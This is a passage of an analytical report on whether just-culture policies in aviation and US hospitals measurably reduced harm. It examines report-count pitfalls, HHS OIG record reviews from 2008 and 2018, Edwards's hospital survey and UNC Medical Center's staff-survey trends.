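# Whether Just-Culture Reforms Measurably Improved Safety

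## What just culture is and how its effect on safety can be measured

Just culture is a policy of not punishing people for honest mistakes at work, while still disciplining them for recklessness and deliberate violations. It aims to encourage workers to report errors and hazards. Nurses, pilots and train crews meet hazards that their managers never see, and they have little reason to report their own errors if they may lose their job for it. Once managers hear of a hazard, they can remove it, ideally before it hurts anyone. Aviation adopted the idea early, and American hospitals began to adopt it in the 2000s.

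Supporters expect a just-culture policy to make work safer. This is hard to check because many organizations judge their safety by counting reports, and the policy changes how willing people are to report.

### Where the line falls

The psychologist James Reason gave the standard definition of just culture in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). He described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to supply safety information, and even rewarded for it, but also know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

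Just culture is usually contrasted with blame culture, which the safety website Human Factors 101, in *Safety culture*, describes as a focus on individual culpability at the expense of correcting defective systems and equipment. David Marx, the engineer and lawyer who did most to bring just culture into American health care, describes a clear example from Parkland Hospital in Dallas in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001). A nurse who made a medication error there received points for the type of error, the route by which the drug was given and the class of drug. The outcome added 5 points if the patient was unharmed, 25 for a severe injury and 70 for a death. A nurse who scored above 55 could be dismissed for gross negligence, so a single death was enough, however the mistake came about. Marx estimated that an intoxicated nurse whose error hurt nobody might score 10 to 20, which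 meant coaching or at worst a written warning.

Reason (2000) argued in *Human error* that blaming a person fixes very little, while granting that it is more emotionally satisfying and legally convenient than blaming an institution. The same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so disciplining one nurse leaves the next to work under the conditions that led to the error. Reason noted that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless.

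Reason also rejected the "no-blame" policies that flourished in the 1990s, under which nobody was punished. In the foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network, a joint industry and government body, he called no-blame an improvement on the punitive cultures before it. But he said it did not deal with people who wilfully and repeatedly do dangerous things, or settle how to tell a culpable act from a blameless one. He had also argued in 1997 that the workforce would not find a blanket amnesty credible. In aviation organizations that had tried to distinguish culpable from blameless acts, only around 10% of the actions behind bad events were judged culpable, so most people could report without fear of sanction.

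Reason classified an act by asking in turn whether the person intended the damage, had taken drink or drugs, or knowingly broke a rule, and whether that rule was workable. If the answers don't settle the matter, the next step is a substitution test, in which the person's peers judge whether someone else, equally competent and well motivated, would have made the same error in the same circumstances. If they say yes, the person is probably blameless.

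Marx gave hospitals a simpler scheme. The 2001 primer listed four overlapping kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation. PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US government patient-safety site, lists three: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. A single medication error, such as a nurse giving a patient a drug meant for the patient in the next bed, can fall into any of these three categories.

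- The nurse reads the wristband but confuses two nearly identical names. This is human error, which nobody chooses. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, a guide from a patient-safety organization, gives the only just response as consoling the nurse and redesigning the system so that the slip is harder to make.
- The nurse skips the wristband check because she knows her patients, and most of her colleagues skip it too. This is at-risk behaviour, a choice whose danger the person does not see or believes to be justified. Her manager should coach her about the risk, and should also find out why people skip the check. Perhaps the barcode scanner keeps failing.
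- The nurse has come to work drunk, knowing what that could do to a patient. This is reckless behaviour, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it calls for discipline.

The harm to the patient is the same in each case, but Marx wants the response to depend on the quality of the nurse's choice. The drunk nurse would therefore face discipline even if a colleague caught the wrong drug before it reached a patient.

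The difficult cases lie between at-risk and reckless behavior. In one scenario from Marx's primer, a phlebotomist, a technician who draws blood, is on an early morning round. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside. The bright lights annoy the patient, so she turns them off quickly and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, where she picks up another patient's tube by mistake and labels that as well. The first patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. The phlebotomist knowingly broke a rule but did not see a serious risk in doing so, so on Marx's account she was not reckless. A policy that punishes every knowing violation would still punish her. Marx suspects that under such a policy she would have claimed that she followed procedure and had no idea how the mix-up happened.

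The US Federal Aviation Administration waived penalties for pilots who reported their own violations only if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate". Yet one American airline found that over half of its maintenance mishaps involved mechanics knowingly breaking company policy, mostly out of habits that had developed over time. A policy that punishes all deliberate violations gives those mechanics a reason to keep quiet or lie.

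The scheme has also kept changing. By 2019 Marx was describing five behaviours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), and a later variant called restorative just culture focuses on who was harmed and what they need, rather than which rule someone broke. Two hospitals that both profess a just culture may therefore have rather different policies, even if they agree on who should draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

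### From less fear to less harm

Reason's case for just culture is that trust leads people to report problems, their reports give the organization a record of what goes wrong, and the organization learns from that record. Kumah (2025), in *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, describes much the same sequence for hospitals today, ending in less harm to patients. Each step needs its own evidence, since an organization can succeed at one and fail at the next.

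The policy must make people less afraid. A written policy is poor evidence of that. ECRI often meets organizations that say they have a just culture when its own observations contradict them. Better evidence would come from confidential surveys in which staff report whether colleagues and managers hold mistakes against people, and from disciplinary files showing that managers had stopped punishing honest errors. Such trust is fragile. Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways, whom Reason quotes, warned that disciplining one reporter over one report could stop the flow of reports.

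Less fear must then lead staff to file reports they would otherwise have withheld. The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that punitive workplaces deterred staff from reporting, but so did workload, inadequate reporting systems and a lack of feedback. If a hospital launches its just-culture policy together with a quicker electronic form, a rise in reports could be due to the form. The policy would be a more likely cause if the increase was mainly in staff's reports of their own errors, and in the wards where fear had fallen most.

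Someone has to investigate the reports. The evidence for this step is the share of reports that led to an investigation and whether the investigators found causes beyond the person involved. More reports can weaken this step if the same small safety office has to read them all.

Investigation should lead to corrective action, meaning a change to equipment, procedure, training or staffing. A log of changes that can each be traced to a report and are still in use a year later would be good evidence of this. The kind of change also matters, because a reminder on the wall could be logged as a corrective action and achieve nothing. ECRI recommends forcing functions and barriers, which block an error physically or through software.

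Last, harm has to fall, as measured by something other than staff reports. The most convincing evidence would be a drop in only the kinds of injury the hospital acted on. If a hospital replaces its infusion pumps after a run of reports, and pump injuries then drop while injuries it did nothing about stay level, the chain is a good explanation for the drop.

The chain leaves out the possibility that punishment makes people more careful. Marx quotes the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, on why one might punish negligence. The threat gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". If that is right, a gentler policy could increase both errors and reports. Marx answers that aviation and industrial injury programmes achieved "tremendous reductions" in adverse events once people could come forward, but the primer gives no figures. Counting injuries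 might settle the question, which the argument alone cannot do.

### Why report counts cannot measure safety

The number of reports depends on two quantities:

**reports = harmful events × share reported**

The share reported is the reporting system's capture rate. Real systems also collect close calls and harmless errors, which makes the total number of reports even harder to interpret.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful events in a year and staff report 10% of them, or 100. The hospital then adopts a just culture and acts on what it learns. The following year it has 800 harmful events, and staff report 30% of them, or 240. Harm has fallen by a fifth, but reports have more than doubled, so an inspector who saw only the reports might think the hospital had become far more dangerous.

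The hospital's managers could make the opposite mistake, because the same 240 reports would also have arrived if harm had stayed the same or grown:

| | Harmful events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| After, harm falls | 800 | 30% | 240 |
| After, harm unchanged | 1,000 | 24% | 240 |
| After, harm grows | 1,200 | 20% | 240 |

If each change is expressed as a factor, the change in harm equals the change in reports divided by the change in the share of events that get reported. Reports rose by a factor of 2.4 here, so harm fell only if the share rose by a larger factor. The hospital does not know the share, and to find out, it would have to count the events that nobody reported.

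In practice, the share of events that staff report is often well below 10%. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a comparison of several sources of data on the same patients, found that health professionals had reported 2% of the adverse events that reviewers identified in the records. It cites earlier work by Sari and colleagues that found a figure of 5% for harmful incidents. The Harvard professor Lucian Leape told a congressional subcommittee that hospital reporting systems caught 2 to 3% of major errors. When reporting is this low, a small change in reporting habits can greatly change the count. If staff go from reporting 2% of events to reporting 3%, the count rises by half with no change in harm.

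Reports are still useful. The same comparison found 441 patients with an adverse event in their records and 348 who were the subject of an incident report, complaint or claim, with only 16 patients in both groups. The other 332 patients in the second group had experienced something that a patient or staff member thought worth raising but that the record reviewers had not classed as an adverse event. An organization can learn a lot from such accounts about where its hazards are, but it cannot use them to estimate how many people it harms.

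People still draw conclusions about safety from the number of reported events. The Global Aviation Information Network advises that any increase in event reporting is a "healthy safety indicator", which would mean that an increase could never be a sign of worsening safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* describes how regulators in England have scrutinized hospitals' reporting rates to assess their relative safety. Neither practice is sound without some idea of what share of events is reported.

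An early success story from British Airways has a related weakness. According to Reason, flight crews' safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, and the number graded severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. The second figure is more persuasive, because crews had a duty to report and serious incidents are hard to conceal. But it comes from the same reports as the first, and it depends on how the airline graded them. British Airways also scanned its flight recorders for events outside safe norms. A fall in those events would have been much better evidence, because recorders capture them whether or not pilots report them.

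The best-known demonstration of the problem is a study designed for another purpose, Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found rates of 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

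The result was the reverse of what Edmondson had predicted. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Edmondson thought it more likely that staff under good managers were readier to disclose mistakes than that they made more of them, and some evidence supported her. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that chart review also found, which is indistinguishable from chance with eight units. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and that ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) illustrates the less open end of the range with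 a nurse who, after making an error, felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

Edmondson studied only eight units, and she acknowledges that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Her data cannot show whether the open units were also safer, but they do suggest that ranking wards by recorded errors may make the most candid ward look the worst.

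### Ranking the measures and the study designs

Report counts are the weakest of the common measures of whether fewer people came to harm, because they can rise both when a reform succeeds and when a hospital's care gets worse. Safety-culture surveys are a little better. They measure fear fairly directly, so they are the natural test of the chain's first step, but they don't measure injuries, and the people who decline to answer may be the most frightened. In Edmondson's study, 45% of the surveys were never returned. Kumah suggests judging a just-culture programme by reporting rates, staff perceptions of psychological safety and the number of improvements that follow from reports, but a hospital could do well on all three while injuring as many patients as before.

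Deaths and accidents are much harder to hide, but they are rare or have many other causes. Reason put a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 at 1 in 11 million on the safest airlines. An airline that safe could halve its risk without the accident count showing it for many years. Hospital deaths are more frequent, but most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. If errors kill ten patients a year and a reform prevents two of those deaths, the improvement is smaller than the ordinary variation from one year to the next.

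Record review, in which outside reviewers read patient files and count the harm they find, is the best of the four for hospitals. It doesn't depend on anyone filing a report, and it detects nonfatal injuries as well as deaths. But reviewers can only find harm that someone wrote down. *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?*, an article about measuring harm in English hospitals, adds that all current methods have problems with reliability, the time they take and detecting change, and that researchers usually leave out harm too minor to prolong a hospital stay. By the standard formula, if 10% of a hospital's patients come to harm, reviewers would need to read roughly 3,200 records from before the reform and 3,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. A study of a few hundred records that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that harm did not fall.

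Even a good measure of safety needs a comparison. Before-and-after studies, which follow one organization through its reform, are an intuitive approach but easy to misread. Hospitals often reform after a bad year, so a return to an ordinary year would look like progress even without the reform. A hospital may also have hired more nurses or bought new equipment in the same months.

Adding a comparison group solves part of this problem. If harm falls from 10% to 8% in hospitals that adopt the policy and from 10% to 9% in similar hospitals that do not, the policy might account for at most one of the two percentage points. Even that point may not be due to the policy, because the hospitals that chose a just culture may already have had better managers and have been improving for that reason.

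Randomly assigning the policy to wards or hospitals should spread good managers about equally between the two sides, provided there are enough wards. That condition is hard to meet. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the climate she observed belonged to small work groups of four to twenty people and varied within the same hospital, so a trial has to count wards rather than patients. With four wards on each side, one unusually good manager could skew the result. Staff who move between wards will also carry the new habits with them.

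To support the claim that just-culture reforms made people safer, a study needs both an independent count of harm and a fair comparison. A randomized trial that counts reports can establish that the policy changed reporting, but those counts, like the 240 reports at the hospital, can't show whether harm changed. A before-and-after study with careful record review may establish that harm fell without showing that just culture contributed.

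## Reporting and patient harm in US hospitals between 2008 and 2018

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice counted patient harm separately from hospitals' own reports. It drew one random sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and another from October 2018, all of them on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Clinicians counted harm from the patients' records, and the office then asked the hospitals which of those events their own systems had captured. Hospitals had captured a much larger share of the events in the second sample. The share of patients harmed was 27% in the first sample and 25% in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

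### Counting harm from patient records

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) sampled 800 of the 1,076,344 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. It excluded 30 because their hospitals were under investigation or could not supply complete records, leaving 770 patients from 629 hospitals.

Nurses first screened the records of all 834 hospital stays for "triggers", clinical clues such as a fall or a low blood-sugar result. A second reviewer re-read every record in which the nurse had found nothing. Together they flagged 244 stays, and the office added 149 more because the patient had returned to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the full records of all 393 stays. They confirmed or rejected the suspected events, looked for others, and rated how severe and how preventable each one was. A group discussed any event that might have contributed to a death.

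The physicians found 299 harm events among 192 patients. About 12% of all patients had an adverse event, meaning one that prolonged their stay, caused permanent harm, required life-saving treatment or contributed to death. Adverse events contributed to the deaths of 11 patients. Another 13% of patients had only temporary harm. For example, one diabetic patient became dizzy after a large dose of insulin before a meal and recovered with orange juice and glucose tablets.

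HHS OIG defines harm broadly, counting events "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). The physicians judged 43% of the events preventable, and counting only those lowers the share of patients harmed from 25% to 13%. The lower figure is more relevant to just culture, which can hardly prevent an unforeseeable allergic reaction. It is also less certain, because the physicians called only 14 of the 299 events "clearly" preventable and 114 "likely" preventable, and they made these judgements knowing how each case had turned out.

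HHS OIG kept the comparison with 2008 out of its main findings. Its test of the difference between 27% of patients harmed in 2008 and 25% in 2018 gave a p-value of 0.37. If the true rate had not changed, samples of this size would still differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. By the standard formula, the two samples are compatible with anything from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about two. A six-point fall would have cut the share of patients harmed by more than a fifth, so the result does not rule out a fairly large improvement.

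The patients had also become sicker. The share of Medicare patients with chronic kidney disease rose from 12.3% to 24.5% over the decade, and 15 of the 21 chronic conditions that Medicare tracks became more common. Patients with such conditions are more vulnerable to harm in hospital. The reviewers' rules changed too. In 2018 they counted more failures to provide care and used newer definitions of sepsis and kidney injury. Sicker patients and a wider definition of harm would both tend to raise the 2018 count, and may hide some real progress. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a web page summarizing this work, concludes that the changes "preclude a direct comparison".

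### How much of the harm hospitals captured

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) traced the events from the first sample. Of the 195 hospitals involved, 189 replied, covering 293 of the 302 events. All 189 had incident reporting systems, but these captured only 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. Staff reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included a fatal case of septic shock and four deaths from bleeding in patients on blood thinners.

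HHS OIG published the matching results for the second sample in July 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals returned surveys covering 266 of the 299 events. Their systems had captured 94 of those events (35%) and missed about 130 (49%). HHS OIG could not tell whether the systems had captured the remaining 42 or so (16%).

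Hospitals captured 14% of harm events in the first sample and between 35% and 51% in the second, depending on how many of the unclear events they captured. The figure of 49% missed in the second sample, against 86% in the first, assumes that they captured all of them. If they captured none, they missed 65%, but their capture rate was still two and a half times that of the first sample.

| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
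|---|---|---|
| Patients reviewed | 780 | 770 |
| Patients who came to harm | 27% | 25% |
| Harm events found | 302 | 299 |
| Events judged preventable | 44% | 43% |
| Events hospitals gave information on | 293 | 266 |
| Events captured | 14% | 35% to 51% |

These figures illustrate the reporting equation. Reviewers found about 390 harm events per 1,000 patients in both samples. At the capture rates in the table, hospitals' own systems would have recorded about 53 of those events in 2008 and between 137 and 198 in 2018. The recorded count would have risen to at least two and a half times its 2008 level while the rate of harm barely changed.

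Part of the rise may come from a change in the definition of capture. The 2012 report covered incident reporting systems, including specialized ones such as infection logs, while the 2025 report counted "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". The two definitions may be closer than they look, because HHS OIG's 2022 report describes the earlier 14% as including other internal surveillance systems. Hospitals also answered about five years after the events in the second sample, compared with two years in the first, and may have lost more evidence of what they had captured.

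How hospitals found the events is more relevant to just culture. In the first sample, nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports and had noticed 24 of the events during routine care. In the second, according to Fierce Healthcare, medical record review flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. TechTarget gives automated alerts as an example of such monitoring, which is useful for catching sepsis. These alerts work even when nurses are afraid to report. Much of the improvement in capture may therefore have had nothing to do with staff becoming more willing to report.

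### Why hospitals missed so much

Just-culture policies address fear of reporting, but the hospitals mostly gave other reasons for the missing reports. In the second sample, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes this largely to narrow definitions of harm. Staff also found it hard to separate harm from the patient's underlying illness, according to KFF Health News' *Many Hospitals Fail To Identify ‘Harm Events’ For Medicare Patients*.

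The 2012 report has more detail. Administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of all the events as reportable, for reasons that included:

- no perceptible error had caused the event (12% of all events)
- the event was an expected outcome or side effect (12%)
- it did little harm, or staff had put the harm right (11%)
- it happened often in hospitals (8%)

Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Hospital safety efforts often focus on falls. Administrators at the 34 hospitals that HHS OIG interviewed said they wanted staff to report any harm, yet none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. A promise not to punish errors would do little to get a nurse to report a catheter infection if the nurse sees it as routine and does not think anyone made an error.

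These figures also give a rough upper limit on how much of the underreporting fear could explain. In the 2012 report, a further 25% of events were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would report them. If fear was instead the reason in every one of these cases, removing it would have raised the capture rate from 14% to 38%, a large gain that would still leave most of the harm unreported. In the second sample, the two main reasons did not account for 36% of missed events. If fear was the reason for all of these, removing it would have raised the capture rate from 35% to about 53%.

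The ceiling is only as reliable as the explanations behind it, which came from hospitals rather than from confidential interviews with the staff concerned. Frightened staff are unlikely to admit their fear to an administrator. Fear could also explain some cases in the other categories, since a surgeon worried about blame has a reason to call a serious bleed a known complication. Periop Leader (2025), summarizing an article that discusses the inspector general's review, lists a lack of psychological safety, of standard definitions and of resources among the causes of underreporting. Fear therefore probably suppresses some reports, but the inspector general's data give no estimate of how many.

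These findings suggest that a reform aimed only at reducing fear would miss much of the problem. In 2012, HHS OIG proposed a list of potentially reportable events to teach staff the full range of harm. In 2025, it asked federal agencies for common definitions and a taxonomy of harm, a recommendation that remains open. If a just-culture programme also teaches staff what to report, that teaching could account for a rise in reports, just as a quicker reporting form could.

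### From captured events to changes in care

Capturing an event helps future patients only if someone acts on it. In the first sample, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 captured events, and 5 led to a change in policy or practice. Three of those five changes came only after staff reviewed the event together with other events. In the second sample, HHS OIG had enough information on 48 of the 94 captured events. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals investigated 17 of those 48, and 11 of the 17 led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring.

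The investigation rate therefore seems to have halved, from 70% to 35%. The true decline may be smaller, because the 2012 figure included informal reviews held straight after an event. Only 5 of 293 harm events in the first sample (under 2%) and 11 of 266 in the second (about 4%) led to any known change. The second share could be higher, since nobody knows what happened after the other 46 captured events. Even so, if hospitals act on so few events, the overall harm rate might stay flat however willing staff are to report.

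Some of this inaction is defensible. Hospitals said they skipped investigations when they thought the harm was not preventable, when they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or when the harm was a known risk of the treatment. The reviewing physicians agreed that most of the events in the second sample were not preventable. A hospital that already uses pressure-reducing mattresses and turns its patients regularly may not learn much from investigating one more pressure sore. But if a hospital decides too early that an event was unavoidable, it won't find out when that decision was wrong.

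Hospitals also underreported patient harm to their overseers. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but that they had reported only 5. Just-culture policies do not protect hospitals from regulators, because they cover only how a hospital treats its own staff.

### Why the national trend cannot isolate just culture

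American hospitals were adopting just-culture policies during this period, but HHS OIG did not separate hospitals with these policies from those without. Many other things also changed during the decade. In fiscal year 2009, Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for certain conditions that patients developed during their stay, and in 2015 it began cutting payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals that scored worst on a set of such conditions. The Partnership for Patients, a federal initiative, began in 2011 with the goal of reducing preventable hospital-acquired conditions by 40%. Hospitals also introduced medication barcodes and surgical checklists.

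Any of these could have reduced harm while sicker patients pushed the rate up. The flat trend is therefore consistent with just culture having prevented a good deal of harm or none. It is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that capturing more events will, by itself, soon cause a dramatic fall in overall harm. Capture at least doubled, but the samples are consistent with at most a moderate fall in harm, unless sicker patients and wider definitions concealed a larger one.

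Other record reviews support the inspector general's estimate of how common harm is, but they do not establish a trend. A study by Adler and colleagues, which HHS OIG cites, found harm in 26% of 21,007 patients at 24 hospitals between 2009 and 2012. OR Manager's *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (2025) mentions a separate study from CRICO and the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham that found similar rates. Yet studies using variants of the same trigger method have produced rates from 9% to 33%, and two older reviews that shaped the patient-safety movement around 2000 found harm in 2.9% and 3.7% of patients. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers defined harm and looked for it, so treating these results as a trend would misleadingly suggest that harm had increased about eightfold.

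Federal agencies that track particular injuries do report substantial falls. The 2022 report gives these figures:

| Type of harm | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Hospital-acquired conditions | down 17% from 2010 to 2014, and 13% from 2014 to 2017 |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | down 40% from 2006 to 2015, and 31% from 2015 to 2019 |
| *C. difficile* infections | down 7% from 2010 to 2015, and 42% from 2015 to 2019 |

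The infection figures are not wholly independent, because hospitals report their own infections to a national surveillance system and, since 2015, have risked losing money if their rates are high. But declines this large are unlikely to be entirely due to changes in recording, and they are compatible with a flat overall rate of harm. Infections of all kinds made up 11% of the harm events in the 2018 sample, while medication caused 43%. Even eliminating infections would therefore reduce the total by only about a tenth, which samples of this size would probably not detect.

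The infection figures are the most encouraging in this set, but they have little obvious connection to staff admitting mistakes. Hospitals can find an infection with a blood culture whether or not anyone reports an error, and central-line infections are now widely considered preventable if staff follow the right protocol. Less fearful staff may have followed those protocols more closely, or spoken up when a colleague did not. To find out, researchers would have to compare infection rates among hospitals that adopted the same protocols, some where staff had become less afraid and others where they had not.

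## US hospitals with and without a just-culture policy

The inspector general's samples mix hospitals that have a just-culture policy with hospitals that do not. Edwards (2018), in the *American Journal of Medical Quality*, compared the two groups and found no link between just culture and public quality ratings. This is weak evidence, mainly because each hospital decided for itself whether it had adopted just culture. UNC Medical Center in North Carolina went beyond declaring a policy and rewrote its disciplinary rules. Its staff became much less likely to say that mistakes were held against them, but they did not file more reports. The hospital's account of the reform gives no figures on patient harm.

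### Edwards's comparison of 270 hospitals

Marc Edwards is a physician who runs a hospital-quality consultancy and specializes in clinical peer review, in which doctors judge a colleague's handling of a case. Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (2018) quotes the main figures from the abstract of his survey. Of the 457 hospitals he surveyed, 270 responded, and 211 of those said they had adopted just culture. The abstract gives this as 79%, although 211 is 78% of 270, so a few hospitals may have skipped the question. More than half believed that just culture had done some good.

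Edwards compared these answers with each hospital's results on Hospital Compare, Medicare's public website for comparing hospitals. Physician's Weekly (2018), which describes the full paper, quotes his conclusion that there were no correlations with public safety measures "beyond what might be expected by chance alone". When researchers test many measures, typically about one in twenty will look significant by luck.

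Peer review was no more effective in hospitals that had adopted a just-culture policy than in the others. Edwards did find a somewhat better peer-review process in the 33 hospitals that rated the impact of just culture as strongly positive. This is weak evidence for the policy, because the person who rated just culture probably also described the peer review, and an enthusiast might rate both generously. Good peer review could also have made just culture work in those hospitals.

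Only 25 hospitals (9%) named self-reporting among their top three sources of cases for peer review, and Edwards found no link between just culture and this kind of self-reporting. Few doctors seem to have reported their own mistakes, though this is the behaviour that just culture most needs to encourage.

Edwards also concluded that widespread adoption had not reduced the culture of blame. The evidence comes from the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, a staff questionnaire from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The national score for "nonpunitive response to error" had barely changed in a decade. But as Lean Blog points out, the national figures appear to cover all kinds of hospitals, not just adopters. They therefore cannot show whether staff at the 211 adopters felt less blame than staff elsewhere.

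### Why the comparison could miss a real benefit

At most 59 hospitals in the comparison had not adopted just culture. By the standard formula, groups of 211 and 59 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would lift an average hospital above two-thirds of its peers. Edwards could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The problem gets worse if some of the adopters changed very little. If only half of the 211 treated mistakes differently, just culture would have to lift those hospitals above nearly 80% of their peers for the study to have the same chance of detecting an effect. Edwards asked one informant per hospital whether it had adopted the policy, and that informant may not have known how ward managers behaved. He notes that managers rate their hospital's response to error about 20% higher than other staff do.

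Public quality ratings are also an imprecise measure of error. A ward that stopped confusing two similar drug names might injure fewer patients without visibly changing its hospital's rating. Still, the ratings reflect some real differences between hospitals. In an earlier study of 296 hospitals, Edwards found that peer review and related organizational factors explained up to 18% of the variation in measures of quality and safety. Some of that could be chance, since 18% is the result for the most favourable measure, but it suggests that a strong influence on quality would probably have been detectable.

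Edwards's data, which come from a single point in time, also don't show what kinds of hospitals chose the policy. If troubled hospitals did, the policy may have helped them catch up with the others, and this benefit would appear as no difference. If better-managed hospitals did, finding no difference would be stronger evidence against the policy. Edwards reasonably advises hospital leaders to be cautious about just culture until someone proves its efficacy, but the study does not show that the policy fails.

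### What hospitals count as adoption

Some evidence from Pennsylvania suggests that hospitals overstate how far they have adopted just culture. In 2007 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, asked hospitals whether their reporting policies incorporated just-culture principles. Of the 118 that answered, 70% claimed at least partial implementation, and 59% said just culture was fully in place throughout the hospital.

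In 2010 the Authority brought in Outcome Engineering, David Marx's firm, to check hospitals' reported progress. Barger, Marella and Charney (2011) write in *Gap Assessment of Hospitals’ Adoption of the Just Culture Principles* that ten hospitals volunteered. During recruitment, many hospitals admitted that they might have overstated their progress.

In January 2011 the patient safety officer at each of the ten received a form with 13 questions, to answer after reading a sample of the hospital's policies, investigations and personnel actions. A hospital could score 22 points. One scored 20, but six scored below 5, and the ten together earned 62 of a possible 220. The answers varied a lot from question to question:

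| What the safety officer reported | Hospitals (of 10) | Points for each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No discipline for human error unless the person had also been reckless | 8 | 1 |
| Consistent discipline for reckless choices | 6 | 1 |
| Discipline that depended on the person's choice, whatever the harm | 3 | 3 |
| Managers who consistently consoled staff after human error and examined the system | 3 | 1 |
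| Managers who consistently coached at-risk behaviour and examined the reasons for it | 2 | 3 |
| Policies that defined human error, at-risk and reckless behaviour | 1 | 3 |

Despite the low totals, eight of the ten hospitals met the test of not punishing honest mistakes. That is the central promise of just culture, but it was worth one point, while writing Marx's three definitions into policy was worth three. The scoring therefore partly measured how closely a hospital followed the model that Marx's own firm taught. The third row is more troubling, because seven hospitals did not consistently base discipline on the person's choice rather than the harm. A nurse could have faced a harsher response because her choice happened to hurt a patient.

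A second questionnaire went to 10 to 15 leaders in each hospital, and their answers fit poorly with the reassuring first row. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that managers disciplined employees for mistakes that might affect patient safety, and that doctors were less likely than other staff to be disciplined in similar circumstances. They agreed more strongly that employees would report their own mistakes when a patient had been harmed (0.83 on a scale from -2 to 2) than when the mistake could have caused harm but did not (0.31), although hospitals can learn from the second kind without a patient being hurt.

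Ten volunteer hospitals cannot show how often hospitals exaggerate. Some took part because their safety officers already suspected a problem, and the exercise took place years before Edwards published. But if many of his 211 adopters were like the six hospitals that scored below 5, he was largely comparing hospitals that use the term "just culture" with hospitals that don't.

Hospitals still self-report whether they have adopted a just-culture policy. Under CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* (2026), a hospital answers yes or no to whether it has implemented written policies to cultivate a just culture. Hospitals were to file their first answers in spring 2026, according to the Missouri Hospital Association's *Patient Safety Structural Measures*, and those that report nothing face lower Medicare payment updates. These answers could have given researchers a far larger sample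 than Edwards had. But according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New ‘structural’ patient safety measure for hospitals*, Medicare plans to publish only each hospital's overall score from 0 to 5, not its answers to the 25 individual statements. Even with those answers, researchers would know only whether a hospital says it has a policy, and if nearly every hospital says yes, they will have very few hospitals without one for comparison.

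### How UNC Medical Center changed its rules

UNC Medical Center, a public teaching hospital with about 850 beds, is a better test of what happens when a hospital changes how its managers treat mistakes. It began using the AHRQ survey in 2006. The survey's original measure of nonpunitive response used three statements: staff feel their mistakes are held against them, a report feels like writing up the person and not the problem, and staff worry that their mistakes are kept in their personnel file. The score is the average share of staff who disagree, so a higher score means less fear.

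The figures below come from *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS*, in which Celeste Mayer, UNC's patient safety officer, compares the hospital's scores with the average for teaching hospitals in the national database.

| UNC survey | UNC Medical Center | Teaching hospitals (database year) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | 36% | 41% (2007) |
| June 2008 | 39% | 42% (2009) |
| December 2009 | 46% | 42% (2011) |
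| October 2011 | 48% | 41% (2012) |
| December 2013 | 51% | 42% (2014) |
| October 2015 | 53% | 43% (2016) |

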